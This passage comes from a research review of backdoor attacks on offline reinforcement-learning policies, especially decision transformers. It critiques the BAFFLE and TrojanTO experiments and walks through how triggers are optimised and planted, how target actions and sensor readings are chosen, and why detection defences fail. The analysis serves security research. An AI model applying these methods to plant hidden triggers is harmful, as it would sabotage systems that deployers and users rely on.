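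In HalfCheetah, the most informative case, the DT kept 92.5% of its normal return with 70% of the trajectories poisoned. The network must have learned to distinguish poisoned trajectories from clean ones, because otherwise it would have averaged their actions, and a 70% share of 1s should have ruined its running. But a trigger in the newest state produced the target action in only 30% of episodes, so the network was probably using some other cue.

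A sequence policy may learn to rely on cues other than the trigger in the current state. In a poisoned trajectory, the earlier states also contain the trigger, the earlier actions are all 1, and the altered rewards may have changed the returns-to-go. The simplest rule for the network to learn may be "if the last action was 1, output 1 again". None of these cues is present when the attacker triggers a single step in an otherwise normal episode, so a policy that relies on them would act normally.

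The original BAFFLE should have less of this problem. It alters individual steps at random, so a window of 20 steps contains two poisoned steps on average. For a given poisoned step, the chance that the other 19 are all clean is 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.5%. The network would therefore train on many examples of a triggered state after a mostly normal history, which is close to what happens at deployment. The original version might work better on a DT than the version that poisons whole trajectories, but Dai and colleagues report no test of it. There is some reason to doubt it, because putting the trigger in every state of the window barely lowered the DT's ASR in their own attack, which edits a trained model.

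### Errors in the published tables

Dai and colleagues report the DT results for 10% poisoning and a target of all 1s in two places, and the two versions differ. The ASR and BTP values appear to be swapped on three tasks.

| Task | Poisoning-rate results (ASR / BTP) | Full results (ASR / BTP) | CP in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.623 / 0.986 | 0.986 / 0.623 | 0.743 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.093 / 0.930 | 0.930 / 0.093 | 0.166 |
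| Walker2d | 0.000 / 0.983 | 0.983 / 0.000 | 0.000 |

CP is a harmonic mean, so swapping the two scores doesn't change it. But the order determines whether the scores describe a HalfCheetah policy that runs normally and doesn't respond to the trigger, or one that responds to the trigger but can hardly run.

The poisoning-rate version seems more likely to be right. There, ASR on Hopper rises steadily with the poisoning rate. If the figures at 10% were swapped, BTP would jump from 0.623 to 0.955 when the attacker tripled the poisoning rate. The other two target actions also left the DT with a BTP of at least 0.71 on these tasks, so a BTP of zero on Walker2d would be odd.

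Some evidence supports the opposite interpretation. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, Dai and colleagues used a BAFFLE-style attack on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, again with 10% of trajectories poisoned and a target of all 1s, and reported ASRs of 1.000 and 0.993. That experiment put the trigger in different readings, which may explain the gap. The paper gives no BTP for it, however, so the policies may have been useless without the trigger.

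If the error is in the full results, correcting it lowers the DT's average ASR from 0.430 to about 0.31 and raises its BTP from 0.719 to about 0.84. The average ASR over all three sequence policies falls from 0.369 to about 0.33. The attack would then look weaker and better hidden than it does in the published averages.

The DC results have a separate problem, almost certainly a copying error. For the target of all 1s, BAFFLE and IMC, a rival attack that optimizes the trigger and the model together, have identical ASR, BTP and CP to three decimal places on each of Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Nothing in the paper shows which attack the numbers belong to.

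If BAFFLE's true ASR on those three tasks affected by the error were 0, its average for the DC would be about 0.25, and if it were 1, the average would be about 0.41. Combined with the correction for the DT, this puts BAFFLE's overall ASR between 0.28 and 0.34. BAFFLE therefore still misses the exact target action most of the time, but the ranking of the three sequence policies no longer holds.

### Lost return and exact actions

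Dai and colleagues conclude that existing attacks are largely ineffective against sequence policies, while *BAFFLE* reports that no offline algorithm it tested was immune. Much of this apparent conflict comes from how success is scored, since the original BAFFLE attack counts as successful if it only makes the robot perform badly.

Dai and colleagues also ran a test much closer to the original, in which they measured a BAFFLE-poisoned policy's return under different trigger schedules as a share of the clean policy's return.

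| When the trigger appears | Return (clean policy = 1) |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.751 |
| Every 10 steps | 0.479 |
| Every 20 steps | 0.558 |
| Every 50 steps | 0.619 |
| For 5 steps in a row | 0.514 |
| For 10 steps in a row | 0.558 |
| For 20 steps in a row | 0.484 |

With a trigger every 10 steps, the sequence policy lost 36% of the return it earned without triggers. On the three robot tasks in the original experiments, the nine learners lost between 36% and 60% on average under the same schedule, and CQL lost between 33% and 41%. By this measure, the sequence policy looks about as vulnerable as CQL and perhaps less vulnerable than BC.

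This is only a rough comparison. The two papers use different scales, since only BAFFLE counts the worst policy's return as zero. Dai and colleagues don't say which tasks or sequence policies the row covers, or what the same trigger does to a clean policy. Even without the trigger, the poisoned policy lost a quarter of its normal return, compared with 3.4% in the original experiments, so a user who tested it might well reject it.

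The low ASR doesn't show that sequence modeling protects a policy either. To show that, Dai and colleagues would have needed to run the same fixed-target attack on a value-based learner such as CQL and compare the ASRs. Without that comparison, the low ASR could be due to the target actions or the whole-trajectory poisoning.

### What a 5% budget achieves

In January 2026, Zhao and colleagues showed that their CS-GBA attack can severely damage CQL despite its cautious value estimates. CQL's losses were relatively small in the BAFFLE experiments, but CS-GBA is more carefully designed and does its damage with half as much poison, altering 5% of the steps. The table gives the average return without the trigger and with a trigger every 10 steps.

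| Task | CQL | IQL | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,430 → 452 | 1,429 → 141 | 2,035 → 372 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,726 → 2,873 | 4,672 → 2,395 | 4,607 → 3,288 |
| Hopper | 1,941 → 33 | 1,057 → 35 | 2,174 → 1,139 |

CQL lost 87% of its return on Walker2d and 98% on Hopper. Losses on HalfCheetah were smaller, between 29% and 49%. The damage decreased quickly as triggers became rarer. With one trigger every 20 steps, CQL still achieved a return of 3,166 on Walker2d and 1,377 on Hopper.

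The choice of steps to poison made a large difference. Zhao and colleagues trained a value network on the clean data and altered the steps where its estimates were furthest from their training targets, reasoning that these steps influence learning the most. With the trigger present, CQL earned 452 on Walker2d after this attack, but 2,972 when they chose 5% of the steps at random and left the rest of the attack unchanged. Because the trigger was the same in both cases, the trigger reading alone is unlikely to have knocked the robot over.

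Zhao and colleagues did not attack a sequence policy, and their method of choosing steps may not carry over to one. A step where a value network's prediction is far off has no special influence on a decision transformer. An attacker could instead look for steps where the transformer predicts the recorded action badly, but this is a guess. Poisoning 5% of the training data is enough to seriously damage value-based learners, but the equivalent figure for sequence policies is unknown.

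Zhao and colleagues also reran the original BAFFLE at 10%, and their results show how much such experiments can vary. On Walker2d, CQL fell from 3,402 to 1,336, a drop of about 63% on the scale used by BAFFLE's developers. The original paper reported a 36% drop for the same attack, algorithm, task and type of dataset. This difference between two runs of one algorithm is larger than most of the differences between algorithms.

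The choice of training data matters even more. On Hopper, BAFFLE used a mixture of medium and expert recordings and reports that the poisoned CQL policy scored 3,075 without the trigger and 2,200 with it. Zhao and colleagues used only medium recordings, and their poisoned CQL policy fell from 951 without the trigger to 29 with it. They point out that poisoning had already badly damaged the policy's normal behavior, since a clean policy scores about 2,000.

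### What a fair comparison would hold constant

A fair comparison would start by training every learner on the same poisoned dataset, so that the recordings, altered steps, trigger, replacement actions and rewards are the same for all of them. The dataset should keep whole trajectories in order so that a sequence policy can use it. The attacker should alter individual steps so that the history around a trigger resembles the history at deployment.

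At test time, every policy would face the same trigger schedule, and the researchers would report both attack success rate (ASR) and lost return. ASR needs a fixed target action, while lost return is more informative when the harmful action varies with the state, so the experiment should probably include a poisoned dataset of each kind. Each learner would also need a version trained on clean data and tested with the same triggers. Training would be repeated several times, and five runs would be a reasonable minimum given how much the results for CQL have varied.

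The choice of learners matters as much as fixing the conditions, because comparing a DT with CQL alone would mix up several differences. It would help to add ordinary BC, which sees only the current state, and a version of BC that sees the same 20-step window as the DT but no RTG. Any difference between the two versions of BC would probably come from the history, and any difference between the DT and BC with the window would probably come from the RTG. CQL and IQL would then show what value estimates add.

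No published experiment of this kind turned up. One candidate from autonomous driving is *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), which uses the movements of other vehicles as triggers. It covers five offline driving agents and six combinations of trigger pattern and target action. Its abstract doesn't name the five algorithms, so it is unclear whether any is a sequence policy.

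## Changing a trained model: the TrojanTO experiments

Dai and colleagues designed TrojanTO for an attacker who edits a finished model. This attacker can keep training the model until the backdoor works and test it before passing it on, whereas an attacker who poisons a dataset depends on the victim's training to pick up the trigger. Averaged across three sequence policies, TrojanTO produced the target action in 72% of episodes, compared with a little over a third for BAFFLE. Results varied widely, from nearly every episode on HalfCheetah to fewer than a third for the DT on AntMaze. Dai and colleagues didn't run the attack on any value-based learner, so the experiments show that sequence policies can be backdoored after training, but not that they are easier targets than other policies.

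### How the attack works

The attacker starts with a trained policy, ten recordings of the same task and a target action. The attacker first filters out the short recordings. On Hopper and Walker2d, an episode ends when the robot falls, so a short recording is usually a failure. If the short ones were kept, the policy could easily overfit to a couple of falls, since there are so few recordings, and start falling itself.

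Next, the attacker draws a batch of windows from the recordings, B_c, and makes a copy, B_p. The attacker picks one random timestep i in each copied window, adds the trigger δ to its state, makes the target action a† the correct answer for that step, and leaves the rest as recorded. Dai and colleagues call this batch poisoning. It makes training resemble deployment, where the trigger appears in one state after a normal history. The causal mask keeps the steps after i from affecting the prediction at i.

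Suppose the random choice in the toy robot's recording is step 3, where the height is 1.30 and the torque is 0.2. If the trigger adds 0.4 to the height and the target action is 1, the copy has a height of 1.70 and a correct answer of 1 at step 3. The other four steps are the same in both windows.

The attacker then computes two losses, with π′ for the policy being edited:

L_p = average over B_p of (π′(B_p)_i − a†)²

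L_c = average over B_c of (1/T) Σ (π′(B_c)_t − a_t)²

The backdoor loss, L_p, covers only the altered step and measures how far the policy's action is from the target. The clean loss, L_c, is the ordinary training loss on the T steps of an unaltered window, and its job is to preserve normal behavior. If the policy outputs 0.3 at step 3 in both windows, the backdoor loss is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, while the squared error at that step in the clean window is only 0.01. The attacker minimizes a weighted sum:

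L = L_p + λ L_c

A larger λ gives more weight to the clean loss, which disguises the backdoor by training the policy to match the recorded actions. The attacker also has the original policy and could have copied its outputs instead. Because the loss uses recorded actions, the disguise depends on how well ten recordings represent the task.

With λ = 1, giving the backdoor its own loss puts 50% of the weight on the target action, compared with 2.5% if a single loss averaged over all the actions. A 20-step window and its copy contain 40 actions to predict, and only one of them is the target action.

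The attacker also optimizes the trigger. Dai and colleagues fix which three state readings it changes and learn how much to change each one. They use the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM), a standard way to construct inputs that fool a neural network. Each step makes two updates:

g ← μ g + ∇L_p / ‖∇L_p‖₁

δ ← clip(δ − α sign(g), δ_min, δ_max)

The gradient ∇L_p measures how the backdoor loss responds to a small change in each trigger reading. Suppose it is 0.6 for height and −0.2 for speed. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values gives 0.75 and −0.25. On the first step, the attacker lowers the trigger's height reading by α and raises its speed reading by α, because the update uses only the signs. The momentum term μ carries over part of the previous direction, so one unusual batch is less likely to reverse it. Clipping keeps the trigger within set bounds. Dai and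 colleagues print a plus sign before α, which would increase the loss. A plus sign suits the method's usual purpose of making a network's answer worse, but an attacker who wants a particular action needs a minus sign.

The attacker alternates between improving the trigger with the weights fixed and updating the weights with the trigger fixed. Halfway through the training budget, the attacker freezes the trigger and updates only the weights from then on. In one Hopper experiment, Dai and colleagues switched every 1,000 steps and froze the trigger after 10,000. Alternating lets the trigger move towards readings that already push the policy towards the target action, and the weight updates then strengthen that response. Freezing the trigger gives the weights time to adapt to the exact version the attacker will use.

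### Results on three architectures

Dai and colleagues tested each attack on the DT, GDT and DC in six tasks, with three target actions and three random seeds, for a total of 162 runs per attack. TrojanTO averaged an ASR of 0.719, a BTP of 0.914 and a CP of 0.701.

The most informative baseline is Input Model Co-optimization (IMC), from Pang and colleagues (2020). TrojanTO borrows its idea of optimizing the trigger and the weights together. IMC averaged an ASR of 0.575, a BTP of 0.853 and a CP of 0.551. The published IMC results for the DC include the three apparently copied rows that also affect BAFFLE, but these matter little here because IMC's average CP must be between 0.51 and 0.57 whatever the true values are.

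The table gives TrojanTO's ASR, then its BTP, for each combination of task and architecture.

| Task | DT | GDT | DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.362 / 0.882 | 0.508 / 0.766 | 0.931 / 0.854 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.000 / 0.982 | 0.967 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Walker2d | 0.990 / 0.926 | 0.418 / 1.089 | 0.995 / 0.982 |
| AntMaze | 0.296 / 0.843 | 0.334 / 0.963 | 0.572 / 0.884 |
| Kitchen | 0.969 / 0.455 | 0.889 / 0.887 | 0.960 / 0.982 |
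| Pen | 0.661 / 1.000 | 0.667 / 0.976 | 0.428 / 0.984 |
| Average | 0.713 / 0.848 | 0.631 / 0.947 | 0.814 / 0.948 |

The BTP of 1.089 should have been clipped to 1, but correcting it would lower the overall average by only about 0.005.

On HalfCheetah the attack was close to perfect for all three architectures. On Hopper the DT's ASR averaged only 0.362 because one target action succeeded in every episode and the other two almost never did. An attacker who tests the model before releasing it would find this out and could choose the target that works.

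The number of action components doesn't explain which tasks are hard to attack. Hopper has three components and Kitchen has nine, yet the DT's ASR on Kitchen was 0.969. That backdoor was poorly disguised, though, because it cut the DT's normal return from 1.39 to about 0.63. A user who knew the clean DT's return would probably notice the drop, but one with no figure for comparison might not, since a clean GDT earns only 0.58 on the same task and a clean DC earns 0.46.

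The DC was the easiest architecture to backdoor, with an average CP of 0.814, compared with 0.649 for the DT and 0.640 for the GDT. It also had the highest CP under IMC. A possible explanation is that a long history protects a policy against a trigger in the newest state, and each of the DC's filters covers only nearby timesteps. However, the DC was also a larger network on the three locomotion tasks, with 256-dimensional embeddings where the others had 128. On the other three tasks, where all three architectures had 256, the DC's lead in CP was under 0.05 over the GDT, compared with 0.30 on the locomotion tasks, and 0.14 over the DT, compared with 0.19. Size may therefore explain some of the difference, which would fit the theory that larger networks have more capacity for a backdoor.

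### What each part of the attack contributes

Dai and colleagues removed one part of TrojanTO at a time. The last two columns below are averages calculated from their full results, with Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d in one group and AntMaze, Kitchen and Pen in the other.

| Attack | ASR | BTP | CP | CP, locomotion | CP, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanTO | 0.719 | 0.914 | 0.701 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
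| Without filtering | 0.678 | 0.850 | 0.657 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Trigger in every state | 0.528 | 0.836 | 0.517 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Trigger first, then weights | 0.507 | 0.911 | 0.517 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| IMC | 0.575 | 0.853 | 0.551 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

TrojanTO's lead over IMC comes almost entirely from the locomotion tasks. On the other three tasks, the two attacks performed about equally, with IMC doing better in five of the nine combinations of task and architecture. One possible reason is that Dai and colleagues ran most of their tests of individual design choices on the locomotion tasks, so the attack may suit those tasks best.

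Filtering also raised the average CP on locomotion, from 0.64 to 0.80, but lowered it on the other tasks, from 0.68 to 0.61. The benefit was largest on Hopper, where filtering raised the ASR from 0.409 to 0.931 for the DC and from 0.019 to 0.362 for the DT. In a separate test with a target of all 1s, the CP on Hopper was 0.130 with the shortest recordings, 0.344 with a random selection and 0.670 with the filtered ones. On HalfCheetah it was about 0.97 in all three cases. HalfCheetah's 1,000 recordings contain a million steps, so they average 1,000 steps each, the maximum length of an episode. If they are all equally long, filtering by length can't have any effect. Hopper's recordings average about 620 steps, so many of them must have ended early.

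The filter's preference for long recordings makes less sense in a maze, where a long episode may mean the robot got lost. Removing the filter raised ASR on AntMaze from 0.296 to 0.657 for the DT and from 0.334 to 0.751 for the GDT. But poor recordings can't fully explain this, because normal performance on AntMaze was better with the filter. On Kitchen, the filter seems to have damaged the DT, whose BTP was 0.850 without it and 0.455 with it.

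Putting the trigger in every state of the copied window, instead of in one random state, lowered the average ASR from 0.719 to 0.528. The DT hardly changed, going from 0.713 to 0.701, while the DC fell from 0.814 to 0.571 and the GDT from 0.631 to 0.312. The paper's summary table swaps the DC and GDT results, but the full results make the correct order clear. The DT may have learned to rely on the current state even when the trigger was also in earlier ones, while the DC and GDT may have learned to need the repeated trigger. Dai and colleagues don't test this explanation. The difference between architectures suggests that a finding about one sequence policy may not carry over to the others.

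TrojanTO also tested replacing the separate backdoor loss with a single loss over all the data, using the locomotion tasks and a slightly different set of target actions. The separate losses gave an ASR of 0.667 and a BTP of 0.916, while the single loss gave 0.474 and 0.938. Separating the losses therefore made the attack much more reliable but slightly less well disguised, as expected when one action in 40 gets about half of the weight.

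Alternating between optimizing the trigger and changing the weights matters, but alternating more often isn't always better. Dai and colleagues compared several alternation frequencies on the locomotion tasks with a version in which the attacker finishes the trigger before changing any weights.

| Switches between trigger and weights | ASR | BTP | CP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
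| 2 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.51 |

Just two switches produced most of the gain. The attack did worse with 10,000 switches than with none, probably because the trigger kept changing before the weights could adapt to it. Dai and colleagues recommend switching less often on difficult tasks.

### The 0.3% budget

Dai and colleagues say TrojanTO needs only 0.3% of trajectories, compared with 10% for BAFFLE. The 0.3% is the attacker's 10 trajectories divided by 3,318, the average number of trajectories in the six datasets. AntMaze, with more than 10,000 trajectories, raises that average. Ten trajectories are 0.1% of the dataset for AntMaze, 0.3% for Hopper and Pen, 0.8% for Walker2d, 1% for HalfCheetah and 1.7% for Kitchen. The average of those six shares is 0.7%, more than twice the published figure.

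Neither percentage is comparable with a poisoning rate. When BAFFLE poisons 10% of a dataset, the victim also trains on the clean 90%, which dilutes the attack. TrojanTO's attacker does not alter the original dataset, but chooses the data for every weight update. Each clean batch comes with an altered copy, so half of the windows in those updates include a trigger, and the poisoning rate counted that way is 50%.

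The attack also takes a fair amount of training. In the Hopper experiment, the trigger stopped changing halfway through, after 10,000 steps, so the whole attack took about 20,000 steps. That is about a fifth of the 100,000 steps for which Dai and colleagues trained the original models. An attacker who can retrain a model for that long, with full control over the data and the loss, has much more power than one who contributes a few bad recordings to a shared dataset.

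Needing only a few trajectories still makes the attack easier to prepare. Dai and colleagues point out that an attacker could collect ten by running the model on its task, which would look like a routine check that the model had loaded correctly. They simulated this by sampling trajectories from the existing datasets. The model's own episodes might be better or worse than those, so the result could change somewhat if an attacker collected trajectories by running the model.

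Dai and colleagues varied the number of trajectories on Hopper, averaged the results for the DT and DC, and found that more data did little to improve the attack itself.

| Trajectories | Share of Hopper dataset | ASR | BTP | CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31% | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| 36 | 1.1% | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 3.1% | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 500 | 16% | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 31% | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

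The ASR stayed between 0.61 and 0.68 throughout, while the BTP rose from 0.87 to 1.00. Ten recordings are enough to teach the policy a response to the trigger, but too few to preserve all of its normal behavior. An attacker with a hundred recordings could hide the backdoor almost completely on this task. The difficult target actions remained difficult even with a thousand recordings.

### Detecting the backdoor

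Dai and colleagues tested several defenses against TrojanTO, but only on the DT, with one random seed and a target of all 1s, which was the easiest target for the attacker. Two of the defenses check for unusual activity inside the network, so their results could show whether the design of a sequence policy helps hide a backdoor.

Activation clustering collects the network's internal activations for a mixture of clean and triggered inputs, sorts them into two groups and treats the smaller group as suspicious. On the DT, its precision and recall were both 0%. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the DT processing states, actions and RTGs together. Activations differ far more between these token types than between triggered and clean states, so the clustering separates the token types instead of the triggered inputs. They describe this as a fundamental security weakness of sequence policies.

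This explanation of why the test failed is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. It consists of a plot in which the activations of a clean model and a backdoored model overlap almost completely. Both models were processing clean trajectories, where a well-disguised backdoor should look normal, so the plot doesn't show whether a triggered state stands out from clean states within the backdoored model. If token types are the problem, a defender could probably avoid it by clustering only the activations at the state positions, where the DT predicts actions.

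Another TrojanTO test is evidence against a general weakness. Spectral analysis learns the usual pattern of activations on clean data and flags inputs that deviate from it. On HalfCheetah, with the right threshold, it flagged every triggered input and only 3% of clean ones, so the trigger left a clear trace in the activations despite the mixture of tokens. On Hopper it caught no triggered inputs at any threshold, and on Walker2d it never caught more than 1%. Even on HalfCheetah, a slightly higher threshold reduced the detection rate from 100% to zero, so a defender who didn't know the trigger would have trouble choosing the threshold.

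Activation clustering can fail on other learners too. In *BAFFLE*, the same method found nothing in four of the nine learners on HalfCheetah, including CQL and TD3+BC, which have no RTG tokens or long windows. Its success varied widely between tasks. For CQL on Walker2d, 98.7% of the inputs it flagged were triggered, and it caught 70% of all triggered inputs. A score of zero for a DT is therefore not unusual, and it is hard to tell whether the architecture contributed to it without testing a value-based learner that has the same backdoor.

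State projection, another defense, tries to remove the trigger before the policy receives it. It uses clean trajectories to find the main directions in which normal states vary and discards everything outside them. This reduced the ASR from 1 to between 0 and 0.33, depending on the settings, but the BTP also fell to between 0.01 and 0.16. The policy could no longer do its task, even when the defender used all the clean data. Dai and colleagues explain that the projection discards important information about the state along with the trigger. Losing that information would harm any policy that depends on it, so the result provides little evidence about sequence policies in particular.

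### Removing it by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning was the only defense that worked well. Dai and colleagues trained a backdoored HalfCheetah DT on ten clean trajectories for another 10,000 steps, a tenth of the original training. The ASR fell to about 0.04, while the BTP stayed at about 0.92. The clean trajectories contain no triggers, so nothing in the loss directly corrects the triggered action. The backdoor presumably fades because it relies on the same weights that produce normal actions, and fine-tuning changes those weights.

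This test also suggests that, on HalfCheetah, the trigger isn't enough to force the target action without the altered weights. Because the attacker optimizes the trigger, it might have worked even on a policy without a backdoor. Dai and colleagues report no test of the learned triggers on clean policies. The nearest substitute is the fine-tuned DT, in which the trigger rarely produced the exact target action.

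However, fine-tuning did not fully repair the model. Dai and colleagues note that the triggered action remained close to the target. If the attacker wanted an output of 1 for each motor and the robot produced 0.85, the ASR would be zero, but the robot might still run badly.

BAFFLE's backdoors were much more persistent. BAFFLE fine-tuned nine kinds of poisoned learner on the clean data that the poisoned steps had replaced, again for a tenth of the original training time, and then presented the trigger every 20 steps. Fine-tuning changed the average return under the trigger only slightly, raising it by 3.4% on Hopper, 8.1% on HalfCheetah and 1.2% on Carla-Lane, and lowering it by 0.9% on Walker2d.

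The two experiments measured different things, so comparing them doesn't show that sequence policies lose backdoors more easily than other learners. Dai and colleagues checked for an exact action, while BAFFLE measured how much return the policy recovered. If the DT's triggered actions stayed near the target after fine-tuning, its return under repeated triggers might also have stayed low. In a separate TrojanTO experiment without fine-tuning, a trigger every ten steps reduced the return from 87% to 16% of the clean policy's. Measuring the same return after fine-tuning would have shown how much of the damage remained.

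The attacks also introduced their backdoors at different stages. BAFFLE's victims learned theirs throughout training, from a tenth of a large dataset. TrojanTO added its backdoor to a finished policy by briefly training it on ten recordings. A backdoor added this late could well be easier to remove, whatever the architecture. The DT result also comes from one task, one seed and the easiest target, whereas BAFFLE's averages cover four tasks and nine learners, none of which is a sequence policy. To separate these explanations, researchers could fine-tune a DT that acquired its backdoor from poisoned data, and an IQL policy whose weights an attacker had edited after training.

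## Which state triggers and target actions work

The same attack on the same task can succeed in every episode or in none, depending on which action the attacker wants and which sensor readings carry the trigger. Dai and colleagues varied these choices one at a time. Actions that drive every motor to its limit were easy to plant, and moderate actions were much harder. They tried and failed to predict which readings make a good trigger. Some of the triggers that worked would look very strange coming from a real sensor.

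### Target actions

The table gives the ASR for six target actions.

| Target action | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| All −1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| All 0 | 0.513 | 0.777 | 0.110 |
| Rising: 0, 0.1, 0.2, … | 0.513 | 0.507 | 0.413 |
| Random: 0.497, 0.695, −0.711, … | 0.413 | 0.420 | 0.243 |
| Alternating: 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, … | 0.435 | 0.160 | 0.253 |

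The Hopper results come from TrojanTO and the other two columns from BAFFLE-style poisoning of 10% of trajectories, so differences between tasks mean little. But extreme actions work better in every column. They also worked better in the main TrojanTO experiments, where the ASR over six tasks and three architectures averaged 0.979 for all 1s, 0.550 for the rising action and about 0.63 for the random one.

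The averaging that squared error produces can't explain this, because averaging alone would make 0 the easier target. It leaves a larger error when the target is further from the normal action, and a target of 0 is at most 1 away, while a target of 1 can be 2 away.

A likelier explanation is the last layer of the network. The standard implementation of the DT from Chen and colleagues by default passes the predicted action through tanh, which maps any number to the range between −1 and 1. The output is within 0.05 of 1 whenever the input exceeds 1.83, but it is within 0.05 of 0 only when the input is between −0.05 and 0.05.

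Suppose the rest of the robot's state shifts u by up to 1 in either direction. A backdoor with a target action of 1 and u = 3 then outputs between 0.964 and 0.999 and always succeeds. A backdoor with a target action of 0 outputs between −0.76 and 0.76 and usually misses the target.

This explanation is an inference, since Dai and colleagues largely followed the original DT's settings but their list of settings doesn't mention the output layer. The results on Pen support it. Pen has 24 action components, so unless they capped the rising action, it would run from 0 to 2.3 and 13 components would be above 1, which a tanh layer can't produce. BAFFLE, IMC and TrojanTO all had an ASR of 0 for this target on all three architectures. TrojanTO succeeded with the random action on Pen in at least 98% of episodes for the DT and the GDT, so the number of components wasn't the obstacle.

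If the rising action was impossible on Pen, those zeros don't measure how well the policies resist attack. Leaving them out raises TrojanTO's overall ASR from 0.72 to 0.76 and makes the random action look like the hardest target. Without Pen, TrojanTO's ASR is about 0.60 for the random action and 0.66 for the rising one, although Dai and colleagues describe the rising action as the greater challenge.

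How often a policy normally takes an action might matter too. Ma and colleagues found that backdoors in online agents with continuous actions can fail because the agent rarely takes the target action. They solved this by writing the target action into the agent's recorded experience. Attackers of sequence policies already do the equivalent, but it may still be easier to train a network to produce actions that resemble its normal ones. If a robot's usual gait often drives its motors to their limits, this would also favor target actions of 1 and −1. Replacing tanh with a linear layer would help separate the two explanations, since extreme targets should lose much of their advantage if tanh is the cause.

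Neither explanation is specific to sequence policies. The policy networks in TD3+BC and CQL also normally end in tanh, so extreme actions should be easier to plant in them too.

### Which readings carry the trigger

Dai and colleagues next used TrojanTO to plant the rising action with triggers in different readings. Following BAFFLE, they altered three readings at a time, and they also tried all 17. The readings are numbered from 0, and their descriptions follow the simulator's standard order.

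| Readings | What they measure | HalfCheetah ASR | Walker2d ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Torso angle, two joint angles in one leg | 0.915 | 0.880 |
| 5, 6, 7 | Three joint angles in the other leg | 0.435 | 0.047 |
| 8, 9, 10 | Forward, vertical and rotational speed of the torso | 0.480 | 0.569 |
| 10, 12, 16 | Rotational speed of the torso, speeds of two joints | 0.000 | 0.200 |
| 1, 10, 14 | Torso angle and rotational speed, speed of one joint | 0.000 | 0.013 |
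| All 17 | Everything | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The two sets that include joint speeds did badly on both tasks. Joint speeds vary widely during normal running, so a change in them may be harder for the network to detect. That would fit the theory that triggers work best where clean data vary least. But joint angles 5, 6 and 7 also did badly on Walker2d, and five of the 680 possible sets are too few to establish a pattern.

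The failure with all 17 readings probably comes from how TrojanTO searches for trigger values. TrojanTO adds its trigger to the state, so an attacker who can alter every reading could leave 14 of them unchanged and do just as well as with readings 1, 2 and 3. But TrojanTO's update uses only the sign of the gradient, so it moves every reading by about the same amount, even those that barely help. Altering more readings also distorts more of the normal state.

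Dai and colleagues fixed the trigger in readings 1, 2 and 3 for their later experiments. This may have put BAFFLE at a disadvantage. The next table compares the two attacks' ASR on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with the rising action as the target.

| Attack | Readings 1, 2, 3 | Readings 8, 9, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| TrojanTO | 0.915 / 0.880 | 0.480 / 0.569 |
| BAFFLE-style poisoning | 0.020 / 0.000 | 0.507 / 0.413 |

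The BAFFLE figures for readings 1, 2 and 3 are the DT results from the main experiments, and those for 8, 9 and 10 come from the target-action test. The two experiments may have differed in other ways, such as training length. But the gap is large, which suggests that the best place for a trigger depends on the attack. The trigger's position could explain some of BAFFLE's poor performance against sequence policies.

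The trigger's position might also explain TrojanTO's weak results on Hopper. With the trigger in readings 1, 2 and 3, the DT's ASR for the rising action was 0.020. It was 0.513 in the target-action test, where the trigger was probably in readings 8, 9 and 10. The first few readings describe a robot arm in Kitchen and a hand in Pen, so there is no reason to expect the best position for a running robot to be best there.

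### Predicting good trigger readings

To choose trigger readings without planting a backdoor for each combination, Dai and colleagues first tried Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to show which parts of a picture an image classifier relies on. They adapted it to measure how strongly the DT's output depends on each reading in the current state. Some readings consistently mattered more than others. On Walker2d, the three most important were readings 1, 15 and 6, and the three least important were 13, 0 and 4. Triggers in either set of three did worse than triggers in randomly chosen readings.

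One reason may be that Grad-CAM rates each reading separately, whereas a trigger is a combination of readings. On Walker2d, reading 1, the torso angle, is among the three most important, but it belongs to both the best set in the table, with an ASR of 0.880, and the worst set of three readings, with 0.013. An attacker therefore can't use its importance to choose between those sets.

A small change to an important reading moves the action a lot, which helps the attacker. But the policy also relies on that reading for normal control, so training the policy to respond to it differently could damage the normal behavior the attacker is trying to preserve. Using an unimportant reading avoids this conflict, but the attacker has to train the response almost from scratch.

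They also tried the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. For a network f with weights θ, it is

K(x, x′) = ∇θ f(x) · ∇θ f(x′)

The eigenvalues of this kernel describe how quickly the network learns different patterns while its weights stay close to their current values. Afzal and colleagues (2024) linked these eigenvalues to how well a model performs after fine-tuning, and planting a backdoor after training is a kind of fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues for different triggers but found no significant correlation with the attack's success. The kernel approximation may break down because TrojanTO trains the model for thousands of steps and changes the trigger along the way. Dai and colleagues also give no correlation figures, so we can't rule out a weak relationship that a small number of trials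 might have missed.

A different method of choosing the trigger's position worked for online agents. In *TooBadRL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found that an attack could succeed or fail completely depending on the trigger's position and value. They choose the position with Shapley values, which measure a reading's average contribution to the policy's output across different combinations of readings. Suppose changing the toy robot's height alone has no effect on the action, changing its speed alone moves the action by 0.2, and changing both moves it by 0.6. Height adds 0 when it changes first and 0.4 when it changes after speed, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.2. A gradient taken at the original state could miss this contribution completely.

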